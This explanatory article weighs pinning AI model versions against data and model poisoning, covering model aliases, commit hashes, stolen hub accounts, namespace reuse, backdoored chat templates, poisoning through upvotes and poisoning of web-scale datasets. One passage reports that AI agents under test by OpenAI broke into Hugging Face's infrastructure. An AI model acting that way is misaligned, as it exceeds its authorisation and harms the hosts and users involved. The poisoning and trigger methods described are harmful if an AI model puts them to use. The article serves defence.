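# Pinning model versions in production as a defence against data and model poisoning

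## Model versions, automatic updates and the ways poison gets in

Pinning a model version means naming one exact version of an AI model in a production system (the live service that customers or staff use), so that the model changes only when someone deliberately edits that setting. Software teams have long done the same with the code libraries they build on. Teams usually pin models for predictability. *Models overview*, a 2025 documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended specific versions for production "to ensure consistent behavior".

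Security is another, more contested reason to pin versions. An attacker who has altered a model or its training data still needs a way to get the result into other people's systems, and an update that nobody examines provides one. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, while model poisoning means directly altering a model's weights or the files that accompany them. Either can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. Organisations that refuse automatic updates hope to keep poisoned models out. How far they succeed depends on what the pinned name keeps fixed and when the attacker acted.

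### The parts of a deployed model

A model is stored as a folder of files, and an attacker can alter any of them. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted. A configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and modelling code uses those dimensions to set up the mathematical operations. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the code and configuration alone produce a model with random weights, which gives no useful output until the loading program replaces them with the trained ones. Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, a site from which people download models, and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading them.

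Two smaller components sit between the user and the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, or tokens, and gives each a number, because the weights operate only on numbers. The chat template is a small program, shipped with the model, that turns a conversation into the single run of text the model processes. It marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins, and it can insert additional text. Replacing either component will change the answers that the same weights give.

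Many deployments also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained separately and attached to a finished model. The common technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter usually has its own repository, and a program normally loads the tokenizer through a separate call, so an engineer who pins only the main weights leaves the adapter and tokenizer unpinned.

An organisation that downloads a model holds all these files. It can inspect them, compare them with another copy and keep them for as long as it likes. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the files, and the customer sends text and gets text back. The customer can choose the model only by name. "Model version" can therefore mean either a fixed set of model files or a provider's identifier for one release of a hosted model.

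### Names that move and names that stay put

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two names on Anthropic's own service. The longer one, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, is a snapshot, an identifier for one release of a hosted model, and includes the release's date. The shorter one, `claude-sonnet-4-5`, is an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer version. It points to the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5.

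A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that, from the 4.6 generation onwards, the company's model names have no date but still refer to snapshots. `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one set of weights and one configuration for as long as the name exists, although the software around the model can change. Google makes a weaker promise for its Gemini models. It advises most production applications to use a specific stable model, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, and says that stable models "usually don't change". Engineers therefore have to read each provider's rules before treating a name as a pin.

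A hub, by contrast, stores each model in a repository that keeps the past states of its files, much as version-control systems do for code. Each saved state is a commit. A revision is the branch, tag or commit that a program requests, such as `main`, the branch where owners normally put their current files. A commit hash is an identifier computed from the repository's contents and history, so it changes when they do. The example in Hugging Face's documentation, for a small image classifier, is forty characters long and begins `ed94a7c6`. According to an answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, the commit hash identifies the exact commit to which the requested revision leads.

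A branch moves every time its owner saves new files, and an owner can delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit. The owner can therefore change which files a program receives if the program requests `main`, or even a tag that looks like a version number, but not if it requests a commit hash.

### Three kinds of automatic update

An automatic update changes the model in use without anyone at the deploying organisation approving it. The change can come from a hosted provider, a model hub or the organisation's own training pipeline, and an attacker needs a different kind of access in each case.

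Hosted providers change which model customers get by pointing an alias at a new one. On 15 December 2025 OpenAI released a new dated snapshot of `gpt-realtime-mini`, a low-cost voice model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the undated name at that snapshot on 13 January 2026. Customers whose programs used the undated name got a different model that day without changing their code, and those who wanted the old one had to request `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. Some aliases are meant to move, such as `chat-latest`, which OpenAI pointed at a newer model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use.

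Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an "auto-updated alias" that switches to the newest stable model when one becomes available. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* presented the `-latest` names as a way to try new features "without needing to update your code for each release". A security team may see this feature as the problem, since somebody would have looked at the new model when editing the code. Google promises two weeks' notice by email for its "latest" aliases, whereas Anthropic's 2025 documentation told customers that aliases would typically move within a week of a new release. To poison customers through automatic updates, an attacker has to compromise the provider's training data or release process.

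With a hub, the customer's own program downloads the model. If the programmer names no revision, the Transformers library requests `main`, according to documentation that a user quotes in *How to properly handle model versions*, another thread on the Hugging Face forum. The download happens when engineers build the software or when a server restarts without a stored copy, so the update date depends on the organisation's own machines and may have little to do with the release date. Two copies of one service, started a week apart, can run different weights. An attacker needs only write access to the model's repository, which a stolen password may give.

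Some libraries close this gap by default. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* shows a list that pairs each model with a fixed revision. If a programmer requests a model that isn't on the list, the software stops with an error. If the programmer has relaxed this rule, the software logs a warning and falls back to `main`.

The third kind of update is automatic retraining, which needs no new release from a supplier. A scheduled job gathers recent data, such as customer messages, fraud reports or corrected labels, trains the model on it and puts the result into production if it scores well enough. Anyone who can contribute to the data can influence the next model, and for a public service that may be anyone with an account. Pinning here means keeping the current version in production until a person releases the next one.

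In all these settings, the alternative to an automatic update is an approval check, in which a new version must pass tests and complete a waiting period before it goes into production.

### Four routes of attack

OWASP, a community best known for ranking the security risks of web applications, also ranks the risks of applications built on language models. The two entries in its 2025 list that deal with poisoning are *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* and *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. Their contents are easier to sort by what the attacker changed.

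An attacker may poison the training data without ever touching the model. A developer then unknowingly trains the model on the attacker's examples, and everyone who uses the resulting version is affected. OWASP names three stages at which this can happen: pre-training, when a model learns from general data; fine-tuning, when a developer adapts it to a particular task; and embedding, when text is converted into lists of numbers, which many systems use to search their documents. Those documents often sit in a database outside the model, so pinning the model does not freeze them.

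An attacker can also poison a model after training by editing its weights directly or training it a little further, then distributing it under a name that people trust. The security firm Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a model it edited to spread a falsehood and then uploaded to Hugging Face. A poisoned adapter can do much the same through a smaller file. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" with good reason, since a reviewer cannot find a malicious weight by reading several billion numbers the way they might find a malicious line in program code. The altered copy affects anyone who downloads it or later builds on it.

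An attacker can change a model's behaviour by altering the files that accompany the weights, and comparing the weight files with the originals will not reveal the change. For example, an altered chat template could add an instruction to the conversation whenever certain words occur, which creates a backdoor without any training. Changes to the tokenizer or the configuration can also alter what the model does with the same input.

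A model file can contain malicious code that runs when a program loads it. The code attacks the machine, including its passwords, files and network connections, and the model may still answer normally. Such code is usually hidden in a pickle file, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Python rebuilds the object by following instructions in the file, and an attacker can add others. Safetensors, a newer format for storing weights, was designed to avoid this, and Transformers uses it wherever a repository offers it. Some models, however, need modelling code from their own repository, which the user must explicitly allow to run. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still urges caution with these models. It advises loading them by commit hash, "as an extra layer of security", in case the code has changed. Hugging Face thus gives security as the reason for pinning, which Anthropic's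 advice does not.

OWASP's supply-chain and poisoning entries overlap, as OWASP acknowledges. The supply-chain entry covers what an organisation takes from outside: ready-made models, adapters, services that merge or convert models, and suppliers whose accounts an attacker has taken over. Directly altered weights fall under this entry. The poisoning entry begins with corrupted data and the backdoors that may result. Both entries include code that runs when a model is loaded, which appears as "malicious pickling" under poisoning and as a fake model carrying malware under supply chain. The supply-chain entry also lists a poisoned public dataset among its scenarios. Neither entry mentions tokenizers or chat templates, though the supply-chain entry's broad language about tampering with external components would cover them.

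OWASP (2026) replaced this list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth, each one place lower than before. The ranks matter little, because a vote among practitioners supplied three quarters of the weighting and recorded incidents only one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security-training firm, places code that runs on loading under supply chain, and corrupted data or model files under poisoning. This split is tidier but still sorts attacks by method and source, whereas the date of the attack matters more to an organisation deciding whether to pin.

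### Before and after the pin

Pinning can keep out poison that an attacker adds after the organisation chose its version, but it does not remove poison that was there before. This holds for all four routes, though "before" means something slightly different in each.

| Route of attack | What the attacker changes | What a pin can keep out | What a pin keeps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The examples used in training | Poison that enters the data after the pinned version's training | Poison that was in the data at training, with any backdoor it produced |
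| Altered weights | The model's numbers, or an adapter's | Altered weights in later releases or uploads | Alterations already in the chosen version |
| Altered accompanying files | Tokenizer, configuration or chat template | Later edits, provided that the pin covers these files | Edits already in the chosen version |
| Malicious code on loading | Pickle files, or code in the model's repository | Code that appears in later commits | Code already in the chosen commit, which can run at every load |

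Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's account on a hub on 10 March and uploads altered weights to `main`. The supplier notices and restores the originals on 20 March. An organisation that pinned the current commit hash on 1 March never receives the altered weights. One that pins nothing and restarts its servers on 15 March downloads them, then gets the originals back at its first fresh download after 20 March. One that pinned the current commit on 15 March fares worst, because it keeps the altered weights until somebody edits the pin.

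Poisoned training data lengthens this timetable, because an attacker may plant the examples months before the release of a model trained on them. The poison is then already in the new version when users first get it, so waiting before adoption helps only if somebody finds the fault in the meantime.

Customers of hosted models cannot pin a version indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company regularly retires older models, with advance notice. A provider stops serving a version after its retirement date, so customers must choose a newer one by then, and they take on any poisoning that entered it before they chose it.

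## The case for refusing a supplier's automatic updates

Companies usually limit who can change a live service. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, automated tests run, and one of a few people with permission releases it. Supporters of pinning object that an automatic model update skips all of these steps. The supplier can change how the service behaves, and anyone who takes over the supplier's account, its name on a model hub or its release pipeline can do the same without a password at the company that runs the service.

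On this view, refusing automatic updates is a form of access control. A company may consider its supplier honest and competent but still not want one phished employee there to be able to change its production system. The company can still install updates once its own staff approve them, and the delay before approval gives other users time to notice problems with a new version.

### Who already requires pinning

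The most explicit rule comes from FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, where banks and technology firms develop shared software and standards. Its *AI Model Version Pinning* is a control, a security requirement that an auditor can check, for systems in which several AI agents work together. It assumes that the company keeps a registry of the models its systems may use. For each approved model in production, the registry "MUST pin an explicit, immutable model version". If the provider changes the underlying version, the company must approve the model again before using it.

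The threats FINOS lists beside version pinning involve no attacker. Without notice, a provider might retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or alter a default setting, and a bank could then no longer reproduce the behaviour it had tested. Pinning would still stop a poisoned release from going straight into production, because it applies to every version change, whatever the cause.

A customer can pin a hosted model only if the provider keeps the old version running. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model* therefore lists what customers should write into their contracts. Suppliers should number their versions and publish release notes that cover changes in behaviour, architecture and training data. They should also announce new versions and retirements, and keep the current version unchanged until the customer has finished moving to the next one. Customers should test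 new versions, prepare a way to roll back, audit which versions they have deployed and record the version alongside the model's outputs. If a supplier later admits that a version was poisoned, the customer can use these records to find the answers that came from it.

Bandit, a free tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes, has a check called *B615* that flags any download from Hugging Face that doesn't specify a commit. Code fails the check if it names no revision, requests `main`, or requests a tag such as `v1.0.0`, which an engineer may mistake for a pin. The stated reason for the check is that an attacker could replace the model files and serve malicious ones under an existing tag or branch name.

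Bandit's check also covers datasets, single files and tokenizers, so an engineer who has pinned the weights but forgotten the tokenizer gets a warning. Bandit rates a missing pin as medium severity and classes it with an older software weakness, downloading code without checking its integrity. Scanners like this check only whether a program names a commit, not whether the files in that commit are safe.

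National cybersecurity agencies give much the same advice. In guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and New Zealand tell organisations to keep a registry of specific model versions that they have verified, tested and approved, and to verify and test each new version before using it. This amounts to a pin combined with an approval check. Here the reasons do include attackers, as the advice is listed among the defences against model poisoning and hidden malware. The March 2026 revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), added advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models behave as expected.

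The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires organisations to have version control for their AI assets and to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Operators must also tell users before they update a model, which is hard to do if the provider chooses the date by moving an alias. The code recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to restore a "known good state". They can do this only if they recorded which model version was running in that state.

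Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reported on older American advice, from 2024, in which the National Security Agency told organisations to run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before redeploying with a new model version. Like the other agencies, the NSA was concerned with what happens between a version's release and its use. As the headline suggests, it was not asking organisations to stay on an old model.

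### A stolen publisher account

The simplest attack on a supplier begins with a stolen password or access token (a string of characters that lets a program log in on someone's behalf). The attacker logs in to the hub as the publisher and replaces the weights, or one of the smaller files, on `main`. If many customers request a tag, the attacker also moves the tag to the new commit. The attacker then only has to wait for customers to download a fresh copy.

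If an attacker uploads a poisoned model through a publisher's stolen account, the download looks ordinary to the customer because it comes from the usual publisher under the usual name. Unless the publisher signs its releases with a key the attacker doesn't have, the customer's software can't easily tell the upload from a legitimate one. Attackers have spread malicious versions of ordinary software packages this way.

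A customer who pinned a commit hash before the theft keeps the original files. Deleting the repository would cause an outage at the next fresh download, but it would not put a poisoned model into production.

This protection lasts until somebody edits the pin. An attacker who stays unnoticed for long enough will also reach pinned customers when they make a routine upgrade, but pinning increases the time the attacker has to stay hidden. A few hours may be enough to reach customers who follow `main`. To reach customers who upgrade every quarter and test first, the altered files may have to remain for months on a public site, where the real publisher can see them.

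The same reasoning applies to the hub itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that they breached its production infrastructure, and CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) quoted the chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling the incident "very weird and unprecedented". An intruder who could write to repositories from inside the hub could alter many publishers' models at once without any of their passwords. A company that runs models from its own stored copies is better protected against such an attack than one that pins a commit but still downloads it from the hub at every restart.

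### A name that somebody else registers

An attacker may be able to take over a publisher's name without stealing anything. Hugging Face identifies each model by the publisher's name followed by the model's name, and programmers write this pair directly into their code, where it can stay for years. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the name. The team calls the resulting attack "Model Namespace Reuse".

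The attack's visibility depends on what the original publisher did. If a small firm deletes its account, programs that request its model get an error, and somebody will probably investigate. If a stranger then registers the name and uploads a model under the old title, the error goes away, and an engineer who hasn't yet found the cause may assume that the hub has fixed the problem.

A transfer gives customers less warning. If a larger company buys the firm and moves its models to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working without code changes. If the new owner later deletes the empty account, the redirect still works until a stranger registers the old name and creates a model with the same title. The stranger's model then takes priority over the redirect. Customers see no outage at any stage, and their code still contains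 the name they originally chose.

Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. Some have a green check mark, which means only that Google has verified that they can be deployed. The researchers found models that still had the check mark although their publishers no longer existed. They registered one of those publishers' names and uploaded their own model under the original model's name, with code that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running the model, which had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

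The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the part of the service that answers requests, and so gained a first foothold in a customer's Azure environment. They removed the code from both models after the tests. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers are gone and blocks deployment of those models.

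Beyond the cloud catalogues, Unit 42 also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names a stranger could claim. An attacker could have reached these projects, but the researchers did not report that any had. Some of the references were in default settings or example notebooks, where a programmer might copy them without checking who owned the name.

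Unit 42 recommends pinning to a commit, but its published tests did not include a pinned request to a name that had changed hands. Such a request should still be safe, because a commit hash depends on the repository's contents and history. If a stranger takes over the name and creates a new repository, its hashes will be different, so a program that requests the old hash will not find it and should stop with an error. If the stranger uploads a complete copy of the old repository, including its history, the old hash leads to the original files the customer chose.

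Failing safely still means an outage, and the repair can undo the protection. An engineer under pressure might delete the revision from the code or replace it with the current commit, and so install the stranger's model. For sensitive or production systems, Unit 42 also recommends scanning and verifying a model, then copying it to storage that the company controls. The service can then start without the hub, and nobody has to make a hurried decision about a missing commit.

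A pin also covers only the code that contains it. A company might pin every model in its own programs while one of its teams, like the researchers, deploys another model by name from a cloud catalogue.

### A publisher who arms the model later

In the attacks described so far, an honest publisher loses control of an account or a name. But the publisher can also be the attacker, uploading a model that behaves normally and adding the harmful part after people have downloaded it. An account called Mir2k did this on Hugging Face in November 2026.

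*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, one of which, Mir2k, had uploaded two of the models. All five used GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the chat template into one file and that people often use to run models on their own computers. In each Mir2k file, the attacker had added a Windows program after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files never reads that part, so the model worked normally and no warning appeared.

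According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mir2k uploaded the files with clean chat templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command unpacked the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control. Loading the model alone did not start the program.

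Whoever ran the Mir2k account seems to have planned further releases. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that it changed both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, when Faisal's article appeared.

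The effect of pinning one of the Mir2k models would have depended on the date of the pin. The table compares three hypothetical deployments. The one pinned on the 27th would have kept the armed template even if Mir2k had later restored the clean one.

| Deployment | Files in use on 25 November | Files in use on 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the newest files every day | Dormant program, clean template | Dormant program, armed template |
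| Pinned on 24 November | Dormant program, clean template | Dormant program, clean template |
| Pinned on 27 November | Not yet deployed | Dormant program, armed template |

The deployment pinned on the 24th supports the case for refusing updates, because it never receives the change that made the model dangerous. However, it still holds a malicious program that another attack could start, and its owners may be slow to find out. After Hugging Face disabled the repositories, a deployment that downloaded the files every day would have hit an error, but one running from a stored copy would have kept working. To find the program, its owners would have had to read about the case and compare their files with the published hashes.

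An approval check might have stopped the deployment pinned on the 27th, since a strange command at the top of every answer is hard to miss. On the 24th the model answered normally, so the same check would have found nothing wrong unless it also examined the file for data beyond the weights. The pin worked in this case because it kept the version the tester had seen in place.

Pinning would have done less against the other account, timdedid. Its three models had a template that, when a user's message contained the words "What is", instructed any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup describes the trigger as part of the models timdedid published, with no later step to activate it. If that is right, pinning the models from the first day would have preserved the trigger.

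The known targets were people who ran models on their own computers. Mir2k's command looked for the model file on the user's disk, so it would normally have found nothing to unpack if the customer used the model through a website. The number of people harmed is unclear. Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November, 1,946 of them from Mir2k, and the headline gave the total as the number of victims. Cornelißen objects that the number of downloads isn't the number of people, and that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The case is good evidence that attackers make models malicious after release, but it doesn't show how often they reach production systems this way.

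A business service could still encounter the same sequence in another form. Düzgün notes that adding a program after the weights doesn't work with Safetensors, because its loader rejects a file with unexplained extra data. But models in that format have chat templates, usually in a separate file that the publisher can rewrite at any time. A template could insert false instructions for an agent without a hidden program.

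Cornelißen advises recording the commit and hash of a checked file, distributing exactly that file within the team, and repeating the check for every new version. Cornelißen points out that the hash can confirm that the file has not changed, but not that it is harmless. A hash can also identify a known bad file under another name. On 29 November, one of timdedid's files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, and Cornelißen identified it by its hash without downloading the model.

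### How often developers leave the version open

Many developers don't pin model versions. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 open-source projects that use large language models. The researchers built a tool to detect nine code smells, which are habits that make software worse without being outright bugs. The most common was calling a model without pinning its version. The tool found this smell in 381 projects (55%), and it accounted for more than half of all alerts.

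To test the tool, the researchers had people label a random sample of files without seeing its results. For missing pins, 84 of the tool's 97 alerts were correct (precision 0.866), and it missed 14 real cases (recall 0.857). These error rates can't be used directly to correct the figure for projects, because a project counts as unpinned after a single alert. One false alarm is enough to include a project, while a project with many unpinned calls will probably be counted even if the tool misses some of them.

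Some of the errors occur because the tool reads one file at a time, so it can miss a setting that a project keeps in a shared file. A detector that expects a date in the model name could also wrongly count Anthropic's newer models as unpinned, because their names contain no date but still refer to fixed snapshots.

The 55% figure is also a limited guide to what businesses do, because most of the projects came from a GitHub search for repositories with at least three stars and a change within the past year. That includes prototypes and hobby projects as well as serious products. Banks that follow the FINOS controls may leave the version open much less often. Leaving it open seems to be normal practice among open-source developers, but the sample is weaker evidence that half of all production systems do it.

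Chenail-Larcher and colleagues argue mainly from reproducibility and audit. If a provider moves an alias, the same code can give different answers with no change in the project's history. Developers then struggle to trace faults, and reviewers cannot be sure which model they approved. Poisoning is not central to their argument, but they measure the habit of leaving versions open, which an attacker would exploit because such a project will receive whatever the provider or publisher supplies next.

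Unpinned calls were concentrated in only about 3% of the Python files, because projects tend to keep their model code in a few places. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending every call through one shared component that accepts only pinned names, and using automated checks to reject aliases before release. These steps would give a small project much of what FINOS asks of a bank's model registry.

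An older study suggests that developers who leave the version open would often miss important changes if they relied on version numbers and documentation to notice them. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) analysed 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. Where publishers did use version numbers, major and minor releases did not differ significantly in the kinds of change they contained.

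Ajibode and colleagues counted ordinary maintenance, not attacks, and the hub has changed a great deal since 2024. Their result matters for security because an attacker's unannounced upload would have looked like many legitimate ones. Publishers on the hub also fell far short of providing the release notes that FINOS wants from suppliers. Only 15.6% of releases included information about the training data in their repositories, so customers would usually have had to ask the publisher whether a new version had used a suspect dataset.

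## The case for refusing automatic retraining

Organisations that train their own models, or fine-tune downloaded ones, decide for themselves when those models change. Attackers can still poison the models through the training data, which often comes from customers. Opponents of automatic retraining therefore want a person to approve each new version before release, even at a company that fully trusts its own staff and code.

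### How a user can steer the next version

Suppose an online shop uses a simple model to pay refund claims. It pays any claim up to $60 above the average claim it paid last month, and a job recalculates that average every month. Honest customers claim $40 on average, so the limit starts at $100. A fraudster then opens enough accounts to make half of all paid claims, each for exactly the limit. The average rises to $70 and the limit to $130. The next month the fraudster claims $130 each time, and the limit rises again.

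| Retraining | Limit in use, automatic release | Limit in use, release not yet approved | Limit in the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $130 | $100 | $130 |
| Second | $145 | $100 | $130 |
| Third | $152.50 | $100 | $130 |

With automatic release, the limit climbs towards $160, where the honest claims stop it rising further. If release needs approval, the shop keeps refusing anything above $100 while it waits. Each of the fraudster's steps depends on the release of the previous model. Without that release, the fraudster can't get a $130 claim into the training data, so the unreleased model gets no worse however often the job runs. A reviewer can also ask why the limit has jumped by 30%.

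If the fraudster supplied 5% of the claims instead of half, the limit would never reach $104. An attacker therefore does best where honest users supply little data, for example on a rarely sold product or in a language few customers use.

A real model has so many parameters that a reviewer may not see what has changed. Some attacks also need only one round of training. A frozen version protects users from these attacks until somebody approves a new model trained on the same data, so the company has to use the delay to look for suspicious accounts, remove what they contributed and retrain.

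### Tay and the spam filters

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users corrupting a system that learns from them, but it is weaker evidence about retraining than its fame suggests. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, and a frozen model with the same feature would have repeated them too.

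Spam filters provide better evidence, since they have to learn from mail that spammers write. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the SpamBayes filter with messages full of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, it treated those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. Spammers have tried the opposite on Gmail, reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

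### Poisoning through upvotes

Many chat services let users rate answers, and some providers train later models on the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could poison a model through these ratings, even though users don't write the answers they rate and each casts only a tiny share of the votes. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote. The attacker words the prompts so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer when it appears.

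The researchers simulated a service's records rather than attacking a real service. They assembled 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary ratings. They then trained small open models of about seven billion weights on this mixture, using a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

One set of poisoned votes promoted an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a reviewer who looked only at overall quality would probably have approved the updated model.

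Honest feedback did little to weaken the poisoning. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. In the refund example, honest claims pulled the average back because they concerned the same number, but ratings of recipes and holiday plans don't contradict a false claim about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is why the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

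The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In runs with up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to what it had known before training. It gave the false answer in 16% of cases only after the researchers used 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and few attackers could supply half of a popular service's feedback.

Insecure code was the exception. After training on the standard mixture, the model wrote code that skipped a check on a website's identity in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, coding assistants are more exposed to this attack than services that answer factual questions.

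A second training method produced an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. The paper overstates this result by calling it comparable to the main one. Commercial models are also far larger than the ones in these tests, and their providers may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't examine. The experiments show that an ordinary user's votes can change more than a model's tone, but not how many votes an attacker would need against a large commercial service.

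### Pinning the training data

A reviewer can judge a new version better if the company knows exactly what data it was trained on. Pinning a dataset means recording its exact contents, so that every training run uses the same examples and nobody can swap one unnoticed. A company that keeps its own copy can do this by storing a hash of each file. If it later finds a poisoned batch, it can work out which model versions used that batch and retrain without it.

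Large image datasets are harder to pin because many publishers distribute only a list of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from distributing the images themselves. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list.

When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, whoever controls an address can change the image behind it without changing the list. Anyone can buy a web domain once its owner stops paying for it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for $60, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image datasets. That is roughly 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. In one test, 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model misclassify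 a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Older lists of image addresses are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.71% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, someone could have spent $1,000 on expired domains and controlled 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some domains had expired in that time.

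To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests. They answered each request with an error instead of an image, so they didn't poison any downloads. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

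Recorded hashes stop this attack. The publisher computes a hash of each image when compiling the list and distributes the hashes with the addresses. The user's download program hashes each image it downloads and discards any that doesn't match. An attacker who buys the domain later can serve a different image but can't make it produce the old hash.

But the check also discards images that have changed harmlessly, such as pictures a website has shrunk to save space. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with a fresh download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, almost all of which were probably harmless. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep many of these, but attackers can design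 a poisoned image to pass it.

After the researchers' warning, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper first circulated, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough if nobody checks them. PubFig and another face dataset had included hashes for years, but most of the download scripts people used didn't check them.

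Wikipedia has a different weakness. Many developers train on its official snapshots, which are complete copies taken on a published schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before the copy stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, if Wikipedia did nothing to limit or block the attacker's accounts. A developer who pins such a snapshot preserves the vandalism, and hash checks will not detect it because the file has not changed since it was published.

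"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes a delay similar to the waiting period in an approval check. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The paper estimates that editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A company that trains on customer data could likewise leave the newest records out of each training run until its fraud team has had time to check the accounts behind them.

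### What a frozen model loses

The world keeps changing after a company freezes its model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from those the model trained on. The model may then make more mistakes even though nobody has attacked it.

Freezing a model can help attackers when they supply its inputs. A spammer can test messages against a frozen filter until one gets through, then send that message to everyone. Retraining would close the gap within days. A company that runs a spam or fraud model therefore has to weigh the risk of an attacker poisoning the next version against the risk of one learning to evade the current version, and a quarterly approval cycle may be too slow.

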